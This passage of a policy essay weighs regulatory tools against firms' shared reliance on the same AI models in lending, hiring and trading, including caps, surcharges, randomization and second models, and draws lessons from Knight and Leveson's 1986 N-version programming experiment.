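| Cap on one supplier's share of a sector | Suppliers | Each supplier's share of decisions | Sell one model under several brands |
| Minimum diversity ratio | The whole market | How alike the models or their decisions are | Add differences that raise the ratio but don't change the errors |
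| Surcharge for common dependence | Each firm | How far the firm relies on widely used models | Rent the model through an intermediary |
| Required randomization | Each firm | Whether firms draw at random and separately | Repeat the draw until it gives the desired answer |
| Second model for high-stakes cases | Each firm | Cases that both models get wrong | Choose a second model that rarely disagrees |
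| Tested fallback supplier | Each firm | How long a switch takes and how well the fallback works | Run the test on an easy day |
| Disclosure of dependence | Firms and suppliers | The base model, data and version behind each use | Report a modified model as the firm's own |

### Limits on a whole market

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, want states to ban any single company, or its algorithms, from dominating a sector of hiring or lending. They don't say what share counts as dominating, and they warn that such a law may not be enough, because competing companies often train on the same data. For example, medical AI in the United States has relied heavily on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. A hospital in Ohio could choose among five suppliers and still get a model trained on almost no data from Ohio patients.

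A cap also requires the regulator to decide what counts as one model. Suppose no supplier may serve more than 40% of the market, and ten lenders of equal size split 4, 4 and 2 among suppliers A, B and C. The "effective number" of models, one measure of diversity, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Here it is 1 ÷ (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²), or about 2.8. If A and B have both adapted the same foundation model, the shares are really 80% and 20% and the effective number is about 1.5, but a regulator that counts brands would still get 2.8.

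Meng and Chen propose that regulators require systemically important financial institutions to differ in their training data, model designs or retraining schedules. Firms could report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their usual risk figures. Meng and Chen don't give a formula for the ratio, but they suggest several ways to estimate similarity from outside. One is to count how often two funds change their holdings of a share in the same direction, then subtract the 50% expected by chance. Two funds that move together 70% of the time would score 0.2. A regulator could calculate this without seeing either fund's model, but couldn't tell whether the funds had similar models or were reacting to the same news.

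Meng and Chen also write that the Financial Stability Board warned that overly prescriptive diversity mandates could make algorithms more alike by limiting which ones firms may use. The report they cite, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains no such warning. The nearest passage is about standardization, and says that models calibrated to similar risk management standards can make firms' risk assessments more alike.

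A rule requiring different models could end up reducing diversity. If a regulator approved four designs as sufficiently different, a firm that might have built a fifth would have reason to choose one of the four instead. The regulator could avoid this by measuring how often models fail together and leaving their design to the firms.

A surcharge would let firms keep a popular model if they paid for it. Meng and Chen suggest a tax on each pair of firms whose orders are too closely correlated:

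tax = ζ × max(0, ρ − threshold)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two firms' orders and ζ is the tax rate. With a threshold of 0.5, a pair with a correlation of 0.7 would pay 0.2 × ζ, and a pair with a correlation of 0.4 would pay nothing.

The formula doesn't account for who caused the correlation, so a fund could owe tax because a competitor had copied it. The timing is also a problem. Meng and Chen estimate the similarity of trading algorithms at about 0.45 in calm markets and 0.85 during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. If orders followed the same pattern, a tax with a threshold of 0.5 would raise nothing on ordinary days and a lot in a crash. Investors who stepped in together to buy during the crash would pay it as well as those who were selling.

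A surcharge on using any model with a large market share would be easier to calculate. Suppose it adds 300,000 a year to the cost of using supplier A. A lender that gains 500,000 a year from A's better model will stay, while one that gains 200,000 will switch. The lenders that lose least by switching will leave without the regulator having to pick them. But the regulator still has to set the rate, which requires some idea of how much damage a joint failure would do.

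Cecchetti and colleagues suggest giving AI suppliers a stake in the outcome, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. A supplier that serves 40% of lenders would then have more to lose from a flaw in its model than one that serves 4%. That would give it good reason to test its model thoroughly, but not necessarily to want competitors with different models. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the law would first have to make clear who is responsible when AI contributes to harm.

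### Random choices and second opinions

Creel and Hellman spend more time on randomization, in which a firm keeps several models of about equal accuracy and draws one at random for each decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed this technique in 2017. In Creel and Hellman's example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model selects all of them except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. If ten employers use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer instead draws separately between the two models, the chance that all ten reject him is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Randomizing doesn't make the employers' decisions less accurate, since each model makes one mistake.

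Jain and co-authors go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects the claims of those who go without. They add that decision-makers who always choose the same candidates learn nothing about the others. Their argument is about scarce goods, so it fits jobs better than loans.

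Choosing a model at random helps only people whom at least one model in the pool would accept. If every model learned from the same data and rejects the same restaurant owner, random choice doesn't help her. Random choice also gives bad borrowers more chances of getting a loan, as separate models do.

Inspectors would have to check how the draws are made. If a supplier drew once per applicant and sent the result to all ten employers, Juan would have a 50% chance of being rejected everywhere. Lenders in the United States must also explain refusals. A lender that chooses a model at random can still give the reason the chosen model relied on, but the applicant may fairly complain that another model would have approved her.

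For high-stakes cases, a regulator could require each firm to run a second model and have a person decide whenever the two disagree. Engineers have used a similar method for decades. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals near Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed.

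In both cases there was something safe to do after a disagreement. A lender can hand the application to an employee, but a trading firm may have no equally safe choice. Switching off its system protects the firm, but the Financial Stability Board points out that many firms doing so at once could make a crisis worse.

Firms would also have a reason to choose a second model that resembles the first. With the two 90%-accurate models described earlier, employees would have to review about 180 of every 1,000 applications if the models' errors were independent, but none if the models were copies. A regulator would therefore need to run both models on its own test cases and count the errors they share.

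### Fallbacks and disclosure

A tested fallback is useful when a supplier fails or withdraws its model, as one did in June when the US export-control directive took effect. A firm would have to name another supplier and practice switching to it. The Financial Stability Board warns that this can be expensive when a firm has designed its systems around one model.

Lenders can become dependent on the same fallback. If ten lenders all name supplier B as their fallback for supplier A, B may not have enough computing capacity when all ten switch at once, even if each lender passed its own test. A regulator could catch this by testing all ten together, or at least by adding up the capacity their plans require. A fallback also does little about a shared mistake, because nobody switches until someone notices that the first model is wrong.

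Disclosure is the mildest option, but most of the others need it, since a regulator can't cap or tax a dependence it doesn't know about. Meng and Chen suggest standard "model cards" for investment algorithms, which would list the sources of training data, the type of model, how often the firm retrains it and how closely its past results follow common strategies. But firms may not be able to fill them in. The Financial Stability Board notes that suppliers may not reveal their training data, so two firms could rely on the same data without knowing it. A disclosure rule would therefore have to apply to suppliers too.

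Cecchetti and colleagues also want disclosure to customers, such as a visible label on investment funds whose strategies AI determines. An investor would learn from the label that a fund uses AI, but not that five other funds in her pension use the same model.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Many of these instruments assume that separately built models will make different mistakes. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. In this method, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a vote among the versions decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

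They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Before the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

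Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, there would have been about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when less than one would have been expected. Eight failed together on two cases.

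The shared faults came from misunderstandings that several people had independently. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle in two ways, with the corner at the middle point or at an end point. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

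Diversity still helped a good deal. The 27 programs failed, on average, on about 700 cases in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on only about 37 cases in a million, so a majority vote would be about 19 times as reliable as a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one case in a million, so a safety engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overstated the benefit.

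Knight and Leveson warned that their result concerned one fairly small program and might not apply to others. Most of the students also had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of describing it inaccurately.

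AI models learn from data instead of following a programmer's reasoning, so the numbers from the students' programs don't carry over to them. The same mechanism may well apply, though, since some cases are also harder than others for AI models, and models from different companies share many errors. AI models may also be less independent than the students' programs, because suppliers often train on the same material, while the students didn't copy from one another.

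Testing can't rule out rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately developed programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Suppose ten lending models all fail together on one application in 100,000. A regulator that tested them on 10,000 applications would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure.

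Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing multiple versions of a program, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. It also reports that people have started to experiment with many versions now that language models write code cheaply. If the same language model writes every version, though, its tendencies could become a new source of common faults.

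Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers might learn from hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and deliberately change the designs. If two lending models both misjudge seasonal businesses because they rely on credit-bureau scores, a regulator could similarly require one of them to use bank-account records instead. Such a rule would be more useful than merely requiring a second supplier.

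### Worse models for some firms

A diversity mandate can force some firms to use a worse model. Suppose supplier A's model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants, B's refuses 6% and C's refuses 8%. Without a rule, all ten lenders use A. Under the 40% cap, four use A, four use B and two use C, so the average lender wrongly refuses 6%, a fifth more than without the rule. The two lenders using C lose business for the sake of the market.

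But without a cap, the 5% whom A refuses can't get a loan from anyone. With the cap, an applicant has no lender only if all three models refuse her. In the audit of commercial AI services described earlier, the rate at which all three services failed together was often around half the best service's error rate. If that were true here, about 2.5% of good applicants would be refused everywhere. The cap would cause more refusals but leave half as many people without any lender. Whether that is worth it depends on how easily people can try again; a patient who needs a diagnosis today, for example, is better off with the best model.

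Requiring different models also reduces performance less when several are nearly as good as the best one. Creel and Hellman's random draw includes only models above a certain level of performance. A diversity mandate could likewise require every model to meet the common minimum standard, and then apply only among those that passed. If just one model passed, the regulator would have to suspend the mandate.

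### More models to check

Using more models also gives auditors more work and makes small failures more frequent. The next table returns to the ten lenders and gives each model a 1% chance per year of bringing down every lender that uses it. A tenth of that risk comes from a cause common to all the models. The last column uses the previous section's invented costs of 1 million to examine a supplier's model and 100,000 to examine each lender's version.

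| Number of models | Chance that at least one lender fails | Lenders affected when one model fails alone | Chance that all ten fail | Cost of examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 2 million |
| 2 | 1.9% | 5 | 0.11% | 3 million |
| 4 | 3.7% | 2 or 3 | 0.10% | 5 million |
| 10 | 8.7% | 1 | 0.10% | 11 million |

Adding a second model removes nearly all the risk of total collapse that diversity can remove, and examining it costs only another 1 million. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, which more models of the same kind can't remove. Further models make the partial failures smaller, which matters if losing five lenders at once would be a disaster. So a regulator wouldn't need to require ten different models, and might do better to spend the money on finding the common cause.

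Small failures also have some value, because they can reveal a fault while other lenders are still working. But this assumes auditors have enough money. If they have to examine four models on a budget meant for one, they may miss faults in all of them.

### Nobody controls the mix

A lender can meet its own capital requirement whatever other lenders do, but it can't meet a market-wide diversity requirement alone. Suppose the regulator requires an effective number of at least 2.5 models, and ten lenders are split 4, 4 and 2 among models A, B and C, which gives about 2.8. If two lenders switch from B to A, the split becomes 6, 2 and 2, and the effective number falls to about 2.3. The market no longer meets the requirement, although eight lenders changed nothing, and it isn't clear whom the regulator should punish. It could order the two lenders to switch back, but that would reward the others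 for having chosen A first, even if the newcomers needed it more.

A cap avoids this problem by making the supplier responsible, since it knows how many customers it has and can turn the next one away. But if the supplier can't sell to more lenders, it has less reason to keep its price down. The regulator could instead auction a limited number of permits to use A, so the money would go to the public, though large lenders might outbid small ones. A surcharge also works without anyone controlling the mix, but the regulator can't be sure in advance how many lenders will switch.

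Rules about a firm's own models don't have this problem, because a bank can make sure that its second model differs from its first whatever other banks use. But if every bank chose the same pair, the whole market would still use only two models, even though each bank would have a second opinion.

### What authorities have recommended

Financial authorities have mostly recommended better information and preparation for failures. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board suggested that authorities close gaps in their data on AI use, check whether existing rules cover the risks, and improve their ability to supervise AI. It considered some concentration among suppliers hard to avoid because AI services tend to become cheaper to provide as they grow.

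Cecchetti and colleagues make more ambitious proposals, based on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee. They want authorities to review competition and consumer protection policy, and to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for the speed and scale of AI. They think that dealing with supplier concentration and uniform models may require fundamental changes beyond today's bank rules. These are their own views and not necessarily the Board's.

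The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The answers could help regulators identify which banks depend on the same technology, but these questions don't require any bank to change its model.

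Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), discussed the choice more directly at a workshop in October 2025 with three other organizations. The more than 50 experts came from financial firms, government, supervisors and universities. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports a poll on what would most strengthen resilience against risks from outside suppliers, in which participants could choose two answers:

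| Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Legislation for AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| More disclosure | 33% |
| Moving AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

The poll didn't offer a diversity mandate as an answer, but participants doubted that simply requiring firms to diversify would solve the problem, because there are few suppliers and switching is hard. They generally wanted the market to determine the choice of supplier. That preference isn't surprising, since some of them work for firms that such a rule would bind, but their practical objection is sound. They recommended considering a regime like the one the UK introduced in 2024, which sets service and resilience standards for critical suppliers. Such standards would make a shared supplier safer but wouldn't make firms less dependent on it.

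The participants did support requiring different underlying models in one narrow case, when one AI agent oversees another. A bank could test whether this helps by planting 100 faulty transactions in the first agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches. It could then repeat the test with a copy of the first agent as the overseer. If the copy catches about as many, the different model adds little protection, even if it comes from another supplier.
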